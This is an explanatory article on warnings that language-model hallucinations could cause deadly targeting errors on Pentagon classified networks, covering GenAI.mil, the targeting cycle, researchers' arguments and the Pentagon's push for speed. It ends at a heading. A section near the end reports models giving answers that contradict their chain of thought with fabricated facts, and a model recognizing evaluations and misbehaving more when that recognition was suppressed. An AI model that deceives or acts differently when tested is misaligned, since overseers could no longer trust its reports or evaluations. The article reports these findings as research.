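# Warnings that AI hallucinations on the Pentagon's classified networks could be deadly

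## What was reported in February 2026

In February 2026 the United States Department of Defense was pressing the leading American AI companies to put their large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on its classified networks. It wanted the models without many of the restrictions the companies place on other customers. Language models sometimes produce false statements that look true, and the military uses its classified networks for work including planning missions and choosing targets. AI researchers, Pentagon officials and the companies disagree about how dangerous it is to use the models on these networks and about who should set the limits.

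The warning about deadly errors appeared in a Reuters story of 11 February, *Exclusive-Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks, sources say*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had spoken to technology executives at a White House event the day before. Two people familiar with the matter told the reporters, Jeans and Seetharaman, that Michael said the military aimed to make AI models available on both unclassified and classified domains. A Pentagon official told the reporters that the department was "moving to deploy frontier AI capabilities across all classification levels", where "frontier" means the most capable models available. The reporters could not determine how or when the Pentagon planned to do this.

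The sources for the plan were all anonymous, but in September 2026 James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, publicly described much the same plan at a conference. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) quoted him naming the secret network, the top-secret network and the still more restricted special access programs as places where frontier models would go.

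### The wording of the warning

The warning takes up two sentences of the Reuters story. In the first, Jeans and Seetharaman wrote in their own voice that the tools can make mistakes and can "make up information that might sound plausible at first glance". The second reads: "Such mistakes in classified settings could have deadly consequences, AI researchers say." The story does not name or quote any researchers, cite a study, or estimate how often such mistakes happen.

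The word "hallucination" does not appear in the story either. It was introduced in retellings such as The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, which warned that chatbots "still hallucinate". The original phrase, "such mistakes", is broader because it covers ordinary errors as well as made-up information, and some of the errors that matter most in war are ordinary ones.

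The warning is hard to dispute as a claim about what could happen, since almost any tool that people use to prepare a strike could contribute to a wrongful death, and so could the people. But the February story doesn't give the figures needed to use the warning in a decision: how often the models make errors on this kind of work, how many of those errors a person catches in time, and how the results compare with the same work done without the models.

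After the warning, Jeans and Seetharaman described the companies' precautions, which they said were safeguards inside the models and guidelines for customers. They reported that Pentagon officials "have bristled at such restrictions" and argued that they should be free to deploy commercial AI tools as long as they comply with American law. That argument concerns who sets the rules and does not address error rates. The story does not show that anyone put the researchers' warning to the Pentagon. Complying with the law would not settle the matter, since a strike that follows from an honest mistake may be lawful and still kill the wrong people.

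The dispute over contract terms is mostly separate from the warnings about hallucinations. A usage policy is a company's contractual rules on what customers may do with its model. A safeguard is a technical measure, such as a filter, that stops a model from carrying out some requests. Both mostly govern how a model is used, not how accurate it is. Dropping a rule against domestic surveillance, for example, would not obviously make a model's statements about a building less accurate. The two issues do overlap somewhat, since a rule that a person must check the output before anyone acts on it would reduce the harm from false statements, though not their number. But someone could side entirely with the Pentagon on contract terms and still think the models too unreliable for targeting, or the other way round.

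### What a language model does, and how it goes wrong

A large language model is an AI system that developers train on an enormous body of writing, adjusting it until it is good at predicting which piece of a word comes next. To answer a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Further training steers the model towards helpful answers. Developers can also connect it to a search engine or a set of files, and the retrieved documents then become part of the text it continues.

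The basic procedure does not check whether a statement is true. If somebody asks who commands a particular brigade, the text that fits is an officer's rank and surname. If the name was common in the training text, or is in a file the model has been given, the most likely continuation is probably correct. Otherwise, the most likely continuation may well be a rank and surname that belong to nobody. Developers train models to answer "I don't know" in such cases, with partial success. Vincent (2026) introduced generative AI to a defence readership in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* and described its output as "convincing but not always correct".

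A hallucination is a false statement that a model invents and presents as fact, although neither its sources nor the world supports it. For example, an analyst might ask what an enemy army keeps in a certain warehouse, and the model might make up the contents. Bad answers can also have other causes, which need different remedies.

- No file mentions rockets, there are none, and the model's answer is "rockets". This is a hallucination. Anyone who looks for the supporting document will find that it does not exist.
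- A five-year-old file records rockets in the warehouse, the army moved them out three years ago, and the model's answer is "rockets". This is a stale-data error: a false conclusion drawn correctly from a record that is out of date. Looking up the supporting document does not help here, because the document is real and the model has read it properly. Somebody has to notice the date, or look at the warehouse.
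- The model produces a message declining to help, because the question resembles something its developers trained it to turn down. This is a refusal. It costs the analyst time, and possibly an opportunity, but it puts no false belief in anyone's head.

Much of what Pentagon officials have to fear from the restrictions they complain about is that a model will refuse a request, while the researchers worry about false answers. The stale-data case complicates both positions, because a model that reproduced the file perfectly would repeat its error, and a tired human analyst working from the same file might too.

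### Unclassified and classified networks

The American military keeps separate computer networks for separate levels of secrecy. The lowest level is for unclassified work, some of which involves sensitive material officially called "controlled unclassified information". Cloud services that hold this material need a security rating. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI tools, is rated Impact Level 5, which according to Vincent is the highest authorization for systems that store sensitive unclassified data. The rating measures how well a system protects information, not whether a chatbot's answers are true.

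The government clears a classified network for secret or top-secret material and closes it to the public internet. The two main ones are SIPR, for secret material, and JWICS, for top secret. A company or its contractor has to install the company's model on computers cleared for the purpose, because the company cannot serve the model to these networks from its public website.

Reuters described unclassified networks as "typically used for military administration", and GenAI.mil fits that description. OpenAI agreed in February to join the platform. Its *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists intended uses such as summarizing policy documents, drafting contract material, and producing internal reports and compliance checklists, along with research, planning and administrative support. People have since used the platform for travel forms and, according to Hale (2026) in *Pentagon officials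 boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, for reports to Congress.

Errors in this sort of work can be expensive or embarrassing, but they are usually reversible. If a model invents a regulation in a draft contract, a contracting officer or a lawyer will probably notice, and if neither does, the department can amend the contract later. The classified work that Reuters mentioned, "mission-planning or weapons targeting", is different mainly because it can end in a strike. Reviewers may have hours instead of weeks to check a finding, and fewer people have the clearance to read it and object.

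The story reported that classified networks can carry targeting work, but not that chatbots would pick targets. Much of the traffic on SIPR is email and slides, and a model that summarizes a secret budget document is about as dangerous as one that summarizes a public one. Access to the network makes lethal uses possible, but in February nobody outside the government could tell which uses the Pentagon intended.

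### How targeting works

Targeting is the military process of finding, checking, approving and striking a target, then assessing the result. The formal definition in Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is "selecting and prioritizing targets and matching the appropriate response to them", and the response need not be a bomb. The Pentagon has since replaced that edition, and web access to current joint doctrine requires a military access card, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart of the publications in force in March 2025. But the cycle itself has not changed its order. Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026), which sets out what officers learned in August 2026, follows the same six phases as the 2018 text:

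1. *Commander's objectives, targeting guidance and intent.* The commander sets the priorities, the criteria for identifying a target, and who has authority to validate one.
2. *Target development and prioritization.* Staff study the adversary's systems and the individual sites within them, and nominate targets. Other staff vet the nominations (is the intelligence right?) and validate them (would a strike be lawful, and would it serve the commander's aims?), and then rank what is left.
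3. *Capabilities analysis.* Staff work out which of the available weapons or other means would have the desired effect.
4. *Commander's decision and force assignment.* The commander approves the list, and staff match targets to actual units, sensors and weapons.
5. *Mission planning and force execution.* The units plan the operation in detail and carry it out.
6. *Combat assessment.* Staff judge what the operation achieved, and the judgement feeds the next round.

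The phases can overlap. For targets that turn up unexpectedly, the cycle includes a faster sequence, which the Joint Targeting School teaches as find, fix (pin down the location), track, target, engage, and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called this dynamic targeting and associated it with operations already under way, usually within the current 24 hours. Deliberate targeting is slower and deals with targets that planners know about in advance.

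Much of phase 2 is reading and writing. Staff assemble a folder on each target from reports and databases, the sort of material that language models are good at condensing. According to the 2018 account, the people who plan the mission in phase 5 work directly from the information and reasoning that the nominating staff attached to the target. If a false sentence about a building gets through vetting, the planners will work from it too, and they have less time to question it than the staff who wrote it.

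### Which models ran where

When the story was published, only Anthropic had a model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Jeans and Seetharaman reported that the company's products were available there through third parties, and that the government still had to follow Anthropic's usage policy when using them. An Anthropic spokesperson told them that the government already used its model, Claude, extensively for national security missions. So the February push was an attempt to bring in more suppliers on looser terms.

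Unclassified deployment was less advanced than the announcements suggested. OpenAI's agreement that week covered only GenAI.mil, and the company said that anything further would need a new or modified agreement. It had agreed to remove many of its typical user restrictions, though some remained. Google and xAI, which makes Grok, had struck similar deals. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported that work on a version of ChatGPT fit for controlled unclassified information only began in February, and in June an OpenAI official still expected to deploy it in early July. It went live on 31 August, together with Grok. Until then, Google's Gemini was the commercial model on GenAI.mil.

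| Model | GenAI.mil (unclassified), 11 February 2026 | Classified networks, 11 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | Live | No |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Agreed; live from 31 August | No |
| Grok (xAI) | Agreed; live from 31 August | No |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Planned, then abandoned in the dispute over terms | Yes, through third parties |

Work on the classified side was also slow. *Google and Pentagon Discuss Classified AI Deal as Company Rebuilds Military Ties*, by Woo, reported that Google was still negotiating over the use of Gemini in classified settings months after the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Agreements covering the classified networks followed in May 2026, but the Pentagon had not finished replacing Claude by 11 September, when Vincent (2026) described a fast-tracked migration in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.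 Later that month, Mazol still spoke of putting frontier models on SIPR and JWICS as a future step, saying "we're going to proliferate frontier models".

### The growth of GenAI.mil

Use of the unclassified platform has grown fast. Harper reported Mazol's estimate that roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI, mostly on models built in-house, when the second Trump administration took office in January 2025. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 and had passed one million unique users two months later, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. (President Trump has ordered the Defense Department to call itself the Department of War, though formally changing the name requires an act of Congress.) The same release tied the expansion to the department's January 2026 AI strategy. Hale reported 1.5 million users in June,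 and Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported almost 1.7 million at the start of July.

The later figures conflict. On 22 September Mazol said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, about half a million of them "pretty much every day". Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) also cited a senior official for its figure. The number of people who used a service in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever used it. Mazol may have been repeating the July total, or the two officials may have been counting different things. A fair reading is that between just over half and two thirds of the workforce has used the platform. OpenAI said in February that 3 million people used GenAI.mil, but that is the number who have access to it.

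People are also giving it longer tasks. By April 2026 the workforce had built 100,000 agents on the platform, which are models set up to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. At the September conference, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the spread of AI into everything "scares me". Harper quoted Stanley as worried "mainly because of capacity", meaning a shortage of computing power.

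None of these numbers measures whether the answers are right. The Department of War claimed "proven reliability" for GenAI.mil in its February release, but the evidence it cited was 100% uptime since launch and robust infrastructure.

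## The researchers' case: how an invented fact could lead to a death

The February story didn't name the researchers behind its warning, but several people made the case under their own names in 2025 and 2026. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper by Withers, Kim and Chiu for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, states their shared premise that many national security uses have "little to no tolerance for unreliability." One researcher would keep language models out of targeting altogether for now, while others want the Pentagon to keep adopting them and test them properly.

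### How far each researcher would go

Missy Cummings of George Mason University asks for the widest ban in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. She wants governments to stop generative AI from controlling or guiding any weapon and from being used in targeting, even as "an assistive tool". The ban would last until researchers can predict when a model will hallucinate and developers have real-world ranges to test it on.

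Her argument is about uncertainty. Software can follow a fixed procedure, such as photographing a marked area from a drone, by applying rules. Deciding what an ambiguous building is for takes judgement about things that nobody has seen clearly. Her example is a plant in Iraq that American forces bombed in 1991. A sign in front, in English, identified it as a baby milk factory. The United States reported that the sign was a ruse and that the plant made biological weapons, and people still dispute whether it was a legitimate target. A model that makes things up, in her view, adds uncertainty where there is already too much. (The example cuts both ways, since people got into that dispute without any language model.)

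Much of her evidence comes from tests of GPT-4, a model from 2023, on planning routes, doing mathematics and diagnosing eye disease, and newer models have surpassed many of those results. But her main objection, that nobody can predict when a model will invent something, doesn't depend on GPT-4. Better reasoning alone does not fix this problem, because a model that reasons well still doesn't know what is in a warehouse if no file records it.

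Cummings took a milder line on AI weapons in general in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. She preferred "rigorous governance and testing protocols rather than outright bans", but still called generative AI "highly unsuitable" for weapons. The two positions are consistent if the ban applies only to generative AI and the testing rules apply to all AI weapons, including those that use older image-recognition software. Cummings also has ties to the defence sector. The US Navy's research office partly funded both papers, and she has advised a Palantir committee on privacy and civil liberties.

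Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that advocates for ethical use of AI, uses a different argument to reach a conclusion that is nearly as strong. An autonomous weapon selects and strikes a target with no person involved, while a decision-support system makes recommendations to a person who decides. Khlaaf argues that this distinction is superficial because, under the time pressure of war, the person mostly approves what the machine recommends. If Anthropic admits its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, she reasons, they are too unreliable for decision support as well.

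That inference depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. Suppose a model describes one building in fifty wrongly. If reviewers catch nine of every ten such errors, one building in 500 reaches the commander with a false description. If they approve everything, the figure stays at one in fifty, and Khlaaf is right that the reviewers made no difference. Her own estimate of the models' accuracy is far lower than in this example, often about 50%, but she doesn't tie it to a task, and a single number can't describe a tool's accuracy at both translating a menu and identifying a missile.

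In March 2026 more than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). They made the narrower claim that the best current systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting", according to the passage quoted in Newswav's *OpenAI and Google workers back Anthropic in legal battle with US government*. That does not rule out models that advise a person. In *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, one signatory, Irpan (2026), also makes an exception for autonomous weapons that fire at a missile already in the air when a person would be too slow to react.

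Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, want the Pentagon to use more AI and think it was right to remove old barriers to adoption. But they are concerned that on 1 May it went from one to eight AI suppliers on its most highly classified networks without adding the staff and facilities to evaluate their models. They also argue that if nobody has mapped where a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and then stop using it.

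In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht, argue that states should have to show that a targeting system works within the laws of war before they deploy it. They want independent auditors to check. They also want tests to cover the model together with its data, its screens, its operators, their chain of command and the speed at which they work, rather than the model alone.

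### From a question to a strike

The public knows little about how American forces use language models in targeting. Claude has run inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, which US forces use to combine intelligence and manage targets. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes Claude's job there as turning intelligence reports into plain language for officers and analysts. According to Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain*, an anonymous defence official said that staff feed a list of potential targets into a generative system and ask it to analyse them. Neither account is detailed enough to trace an error through, so the following case is hypothetical and builds on the warehouse from earlier.

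Forty reports mention the warehouse, and none of them records what is inside. An analyst with two hours to finish an entry on it asks the model which munitions it holds. The question assumes that there are some, and the model may answer as if that were true. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), which draws on long exchanges with Microsoft's Copilot, lists the chatbot's "yes man" attitude and its failure to admit that something can't be done as sources of inaccurate information, in addition to hallucination. It would help if the analyst instead asked what the reports record about the contents, if anything, and told the model that "nothing" is an acceptable answer.

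The model generates a sentence placing 122-millimetre rockets in the northern bay. A program or a second model could compare the sentence with the forty reports and mark it as unsupported. Giving a model the right documents makes invention less likely but doesn't rule it out. Cummings cites an experiment in which an earlier-generation model still hallucinated when summarizing news with the help of retrieved documents.

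Next the analyst asks for a paragraph on everything known about the building. The reply has five sentences. Four are accurate, but the fifth, about the rockets, is invented and written in the same style as the rest. Kane and Chaudhry worry that operators will defer to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates. If each sentence linked to the passage behind it, the analyst could follow the fifth link and find no support for the claim. That might take a minute, and any later check would take more effort.

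Suppose the analyst skips it and pastes the paragraph into an intelligence report, a finding in a standard format that goes to commanders who may act on it. The report has a number, a date and a grid reference, but not the conversation that produced it. A senior analyst reviews it and can ask for the sources, and the staff who vet the target should ask again. A label could also help. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, puts a notice on machine-made intelligence. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* quoted its then director, Frank Whitworth, as saying the notice acknowledges that the product "has not been touched by human hands". But that wording would not obviously cover a report that a person wrote from a chatbot's summary. Once the report is filed, somebody else's model can retrieve it the next month and cite it as a source for the claim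 about the rockets.

The commander sees the warehouse on a list, along with a lawyer's opinion and an estimate of the number of civilians nearby. The laws of war forbid an attack that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with its expected military advantage. An invented stockpile raises the apparent advantage, so it can make more deaths look acceptable, and even a careful lawyer will get the comparison wrong. A commander can stop the error here by asking how anyone knows the rockets are there or by sending a drone to look. The main obstacle is a shortage of time. Defense One (2026) quoted a former senior military official describing a conflict about two weeks in, when the prepared targets are running out: "Now you're demanding targets. Well, how fast can you generate targets?"

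Someone watching the building through an aircraft's camera may notice workers carrying sacks of flour and call off the attack. That is much less likely with a cruise missile fired at coordinates from hundreds of kilometres away. Afterwards, staff assess whether the weapon destroyed the building. Unless someone searches the rubble or the victims' families get a hearing, the false report of rockets may never be corrected.

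So the mistake has to get past an analyst, a reviewer, the vetting staff, a lawyer, a commander and perhaps a pilot. When all of them read the same paragraph, they amount to little more than one check. Having so many people involved would be reassuring if each of them looked at different evidence.

The closest thing to a documented case comes from an Associated Press investigation into the Israeli military's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic, which Khlaaf described in the Democracy Now! interview *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. A model mistranslated a word for something like "payment" as "payload", which put people on a target list, but someone caught the error before a strike. The case shows that a model's mistake can reach a target list and still be caught there. It doesn't show how often checks fail, because the errors that nobody catches are the least likely to reach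 a journalist.

Some critics think this line of argument focuses on the wrong part of the system. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, on the American strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, blames "automated bureaucratic machinery" much older than chatbots. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, consider the primary failure in AI-assisted targeting to be governance rather than technology, because incentives, opacity and deference to the machine undermine the control of the person formally in charge. These critics disagree with Khlaaf less than they seem to, since an invented fact leads to a strike only when the process is careless, and a careless process will also pass on errors from other sources.

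### One ship in 10,000

Searching for something rare causes trouble of its own, even when the model is accurate by ordinary standards. Suppose a navy has the manifests of 10,000 ships and one of them hides weapons parts. It runs all of them through a language model that flags 95% of the manifests that really do hide parts and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the others. On average, the results look like this:

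| | Hides weapons parts | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.95 | 50 | 51 |
| Not flagged | 0.05 | 9,949 | 9,949 |
| Total | 1 | 9,999 | 10,000 |

The model raises about 50 false alarms for one true one. The chance that a flagged ship is guilty is therefore

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.005 × 9,999) ≈ 0.019,

or about 2%. The model makes few mistakes per manifest, but there are nearly 10,000 innocent manifests for it to make them on. The share of guilty manifests at the start is the base rate, and people tend to forget it when they hear "95%".

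All of these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on some of them. The calculation assumes that every manifest is equally suspicious beforehand, that the model's error rates are the same for all of them, and that smugglers don't learn what the model flags. If intelligence officers first narrowed the search to routes on which one ship in 100 carries parts, the same model's flags would be right about 66% of the time. At the original base rate, the model would have to flag only about one in 10,500 innocent manifests for its flags to be right half the time.

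Whether 2% is bad depends on what a flag is for. If a flag means that somebody should read the manifest, the model is very useful, because it has reduced 10,000 documents to 51, and any particular unflagged ship has about a one in 200,000 chance of being guilty. If a flag means that armed sailors should board the ship, the navy will board about 50 innocent ships for every guilty one it finds. Hallucination makes the second use more tempting, because a model can attach a reason to each flag (for example, that the declared pump housings match the casing of a known missile), and the 50 false reasons may sound as convincing as the true one.

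Independent confirmation makes a flag much more reliable. Suppose a port inspector examines the cargo of each flagged ship, with the same error rates as the model but mistakes on different ships. A ship that fails both tests is guilty about 78% of the time, compared with 2% for the model's flag alone, though even 78% should not be enough for a lethal strike. An officer who reads only the model's explanation adds much less. If this officer agrees with 95% of the true alarms and half of the false ones, the figure rises only from 2% to about 3.5%.

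Checking one model with another may also fail, because two models that learned from similar text may invent similar things. The think tank CNAS says this kind of check is reliable only if the second model is capable enough and sufficiently independent of the first. Its paper suggests that agencies in sensitive fields consider buying from at least two developers. Even then, two models reading the same false report would probably repeat it, and someone would still have to look at the ship to check the report.

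### What secrecy adds

When a public chatbot invents a court case, lawyers and journalists notice, academics write papers about it, and the company finds out. On a top-secret network, only cleared staff can see the mistake, and they have other work to do. The outside researchers who could measure how often such mistakes happen don't have access.

Intelligence agencies also limit people with clearances to the secret material their work requires, so a planner may be allowed to read a summary but not the intercept behind it. In the warehouse case, the reader may be unable to open the link that would have exposed the error about the rockets, and would then have to rely on someone earlier in the process having checked the source.

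The company that made the model may not be able to see the error. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models, and no "kill switch" for them, once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). An Associated Press story in Newsday said the filing aimed to debunk the government's case that the company was a supply chain risk, so Anthropic had a strong reason to stress how little control it had. If the statement is true, generals need not worry that the contractor will meddle in operations, but they also can't rely on it to notice a pattern of invented munitions and correct it. Anthropic also pointed out that the Pentagon can test models before deployment, which leaves the Pentagon with most of the work of finding their errors.

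Finally, the military may not record what went wrong, let alone publish it. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026) concerns Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American strike in Iraq in February 2024. US Central Command's chief technology officer said at the time that machine learning had helped identify the more than 85 targets of that night's raids. Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths in war, and *The Independent* asked whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson first replied that there was no indication of AI at any point in the targeting process, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the officer had described. Airwars also read hundreds of the military's reviews of civilian harm and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose targets.

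The software in that case recognized objects in images, so the case is no evidence about chatbots inventing facts, but it does show a gap in the records. If a military can't tell whether a tool contributed to a particular death, it can't count the deaths the tool contributed to, so neither side of this dispute has a count to cite.

Khlaaf adds that the scale and workings of language models make it very hard to tell whether a given recommendation came from faulty data, an instruction or hallucination. That is fair about the model's inner workings but too pessimistic about the warehouse example. A saved copy of the question, the retrieved documents and the answer would show within minutes whether any document mentioned rockets, though not why the model made them up. Such logs are cheap to keep, and secrecy doesn't prevent keeping them.

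Closed networks also have advantages. A model that works only from vetted reports can't pick up a falsehood that an enemy recently planted on a public website, although it may have absorbed older ones in training. Intelligence analysts also have more practice than most chatbot users at doubting what they read. Nobody has published measurements showing whether these advantages make up for the loss of outside scrutiny.

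### Misalignment is a different worry

*Off Target* discusses hallucination only briefly. Its main subject is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its users did not intend. One of its examples is an experiment in which researchers trained a program to reach a coin in a series of obstacle courses, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the right-hand end anyway, because it had learned "go right" instead of "get the coin".

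Hallucination is a reliability failure, like those of older weapons, and a model can hallucinate without pursuing any goal. CNAS cites the Patriot missile battery whose timing error in 1991 let through an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. Making a model more capable usually helps with that kind of failure, but it may make misalignment more harmful. CNAS points out that if a targeting system has learned to pick the wrong targets, a more capable version may only get better at finding them. A misaligned model might also keep working towards the wrong goal, so that its errors reinforce one another, while an unreliable model's errors would be more scattered.

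A model can also show bad judgement without inventing facts or having hidden aims. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested three language models in simulated crises and found that all of them carried a significant risk of suggesting strikes that cross legal red lines. Checking the facts in the target folder would not catch such a suggestion, because the facts may be right.

The boundary between hallucination and misalignment is sometimes unclear. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations like those of its real users and examined its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. CNAS reports that the answers sometimes contradicted this reasoning, including with fabricated facts and citations. To a commander, such a fabrication would look just like the invented rockets, and the same check of the source would expose it.

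Khlaaf argues that AI companies' attention to autonomy and intentions displaces the older engineering question of whether a system is accurate and fit for its purpose, and lets the people who built and deployed it blame the machine. Her complaint about priorities is reasonable, but hallucination and misalignment are still separate problems that call for different tests. Evaluators can learn a lot about hallucination by asking a model thousands of questions with known answers, but when they look for misalignment they have to allow for the possibility that the model may behave differently when tested. CNAS notes that in some of Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognizing that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time, up from less than 10% for the model before it. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with that recognition,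 the model misbehaved more often.

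## The Pentagon's case: lawful use, human decisions and the cost of delay

Pentagon officials have talked far more about getting AI models quickly, and on their own terms, than about what happens when a model invents something. They broadly argue that elected officials and the law, rather than suppliers, should set the limits on military AI, and that people decide what to strike. Military staffs collect more information than they can read, they say, and models can read it for them. They also warn that a force that adopts AI slowly may lose to one that adopts it faster. If that happens, "American service members will pay the price in combat", Emil Michael told a House subcommittee on 14 May 2026, according to the transcript in Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*.

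The Pentagon's case allows for some model errors, but it depends on people catching most of the ones that matter and on delay doing more harm than the ones they miss.

### The January 2026 strategy

The policy comes from an AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) adopted on 9 January. In the six-page memorandum, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and set up seven projects, each with one accountable leader and monthly progress reports. One project, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). Hegseth wanted another, GenAI.mil, to offer leading models "at all classification levels". The memorandum had therefore already outlined the plan that anonymous sources described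 to Reuters a month later.

The memorandum's best-known sentence comes under the heading "Speed Wins", where Hegseth told the department to put speed first because "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment. If he meant it as AI researchers usually do, he was accepting a risk of misaligned models and not addressing hallucination. The memorandum doesn't contain the words "hallucination", "accuracy" or "error", though its classified annexes may cover those subjects. But his reasoning also applies to hallucination, because checking a model for invented facts delays it too.

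Hegseth's instruction on testing is ambiguous. He told the department to eliminate "blockers to data sharing, Authorizations to Operate (ATOs), test and evaluation and certification", along with contracting, hiring and other policies that slow down experiments and fielding. An authorization to operate is the security approval a system needs before it can run on a military network. The "blockers" could be whatever delays tests, such as a shortage of testers, or the tests themselves. Owen West, who runs the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, was clearer at the May hearing. According to Rev's transcript, he listed "testing and evaluation that delay technology delivery" among the barriers his unit was removing.

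Hegseth also had Michael's office set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wanted new models in service within 30 days of public release and made this a primary criterion for buying them. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight told defence contractors to expect less time for testing and authorization as a result.

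On 12 January Hegseth gave a speech about the strategy at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas. *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Lopez's account for the department's own news service, quotes him as saying, "Speed wins; speed dominates." He called barriers to testing, data sharing and contracting "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", and redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department.

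Hegseth was talking about ideology, though that definition could also have addressed the researchers' concerns, since a model that invents a stockpile is not objectively truthful. The memorandum bans models with ideological tuning that distorts their answers, and it gives Stanley's office 90 days, until 9 April, to write benchmarks for "model objectivity". It does not specify whether those benchmarks should count invented facts. The measures it does specify are deployment speed, the length of operational cycles, usage and mission impact, and future funding depends mainly on the last two. Heavy use doesn't show that a tool is accurate, and measuring mission impact would reveal errors only if somebody looked for wrongful strikes.

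Instead of long tests before deployment, Hegseth proposes constant testing in the field. The Pentagon would give operators the tool, collect their complaints "within days not years", and push out a fix. Commercial software companies work this way, and it finds faults that laboratory tests would miss. The method suits GenAI.mil, where someone who asks for a draft contract can see that a clause is wrong. It works much less well for targeting, because an operator who receives a false description of a building may never learn that it was false, and so could not report it.

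### The cost of delay

Officials argue for speed mostly because of China. Hegseth told a Senate committee on 30 April that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" and named targeting as one area where AI gives an advantage, according to Good Morning America (2026). At a hearing on 19 May, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, compared the contest to the nuclear race and said China was about 6 to 12 months behind, according to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026). People in the Trump administration who resist calls for a slowdown believe the US leads by roughly six months, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August.

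A war between the United States and China could kill far more people than any plausible number of targeting errors, so the argument for speed is hard to dismiss. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100,000 more Americans would die in such a war if their side had the worse AI, and that slower adoption made this outcome more likely by a tenth of a percentage point. Slower adoption would then cause an expected 100 additional American deaths. With numbers like these, a careful official could accept some errors for the sake of speed.

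The weak point in the argument is the size of the effect, which neither Hegseth nor Michael has estimated. Testing each new model for a month would keep the military a constant one month behind where it could have been, so a six-month lead would become a five-month lead and stay there. During that month, troops would still have the previous model. They would lose only the newer version's improvements, which could include some accuracy if it makes fewer mistakes. That loss is much smaller than the difference between having AI and not having it. If officials mean the older delays, in which software took years to arrive, the harm is large, but a month of testing did not cause those delays.

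The balance between the harm from delay and the harm from mistakes also varies with the task. Delaying a chatbot does some harm in every office that writes reports, and its mistakes there mostly do little, so Hegseth's sentence is probably right about most of GenAI.mil. It is much less obviously right about a folder of targets, but the memorandum applies the same judgement to both.

The department's speed in adopting new models has varied widely. An official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of the commercial release. That leaves almost no time for the government's own tests, unless Google handed the model over early. Hegseth said in January that Grok would join GenAI.mil that month, but it didn't arrive until 31 August.

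Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reported at the end of May that some military leaders do not share the Pentagon's urgency about battlefield AI.

### "Any lawful use"

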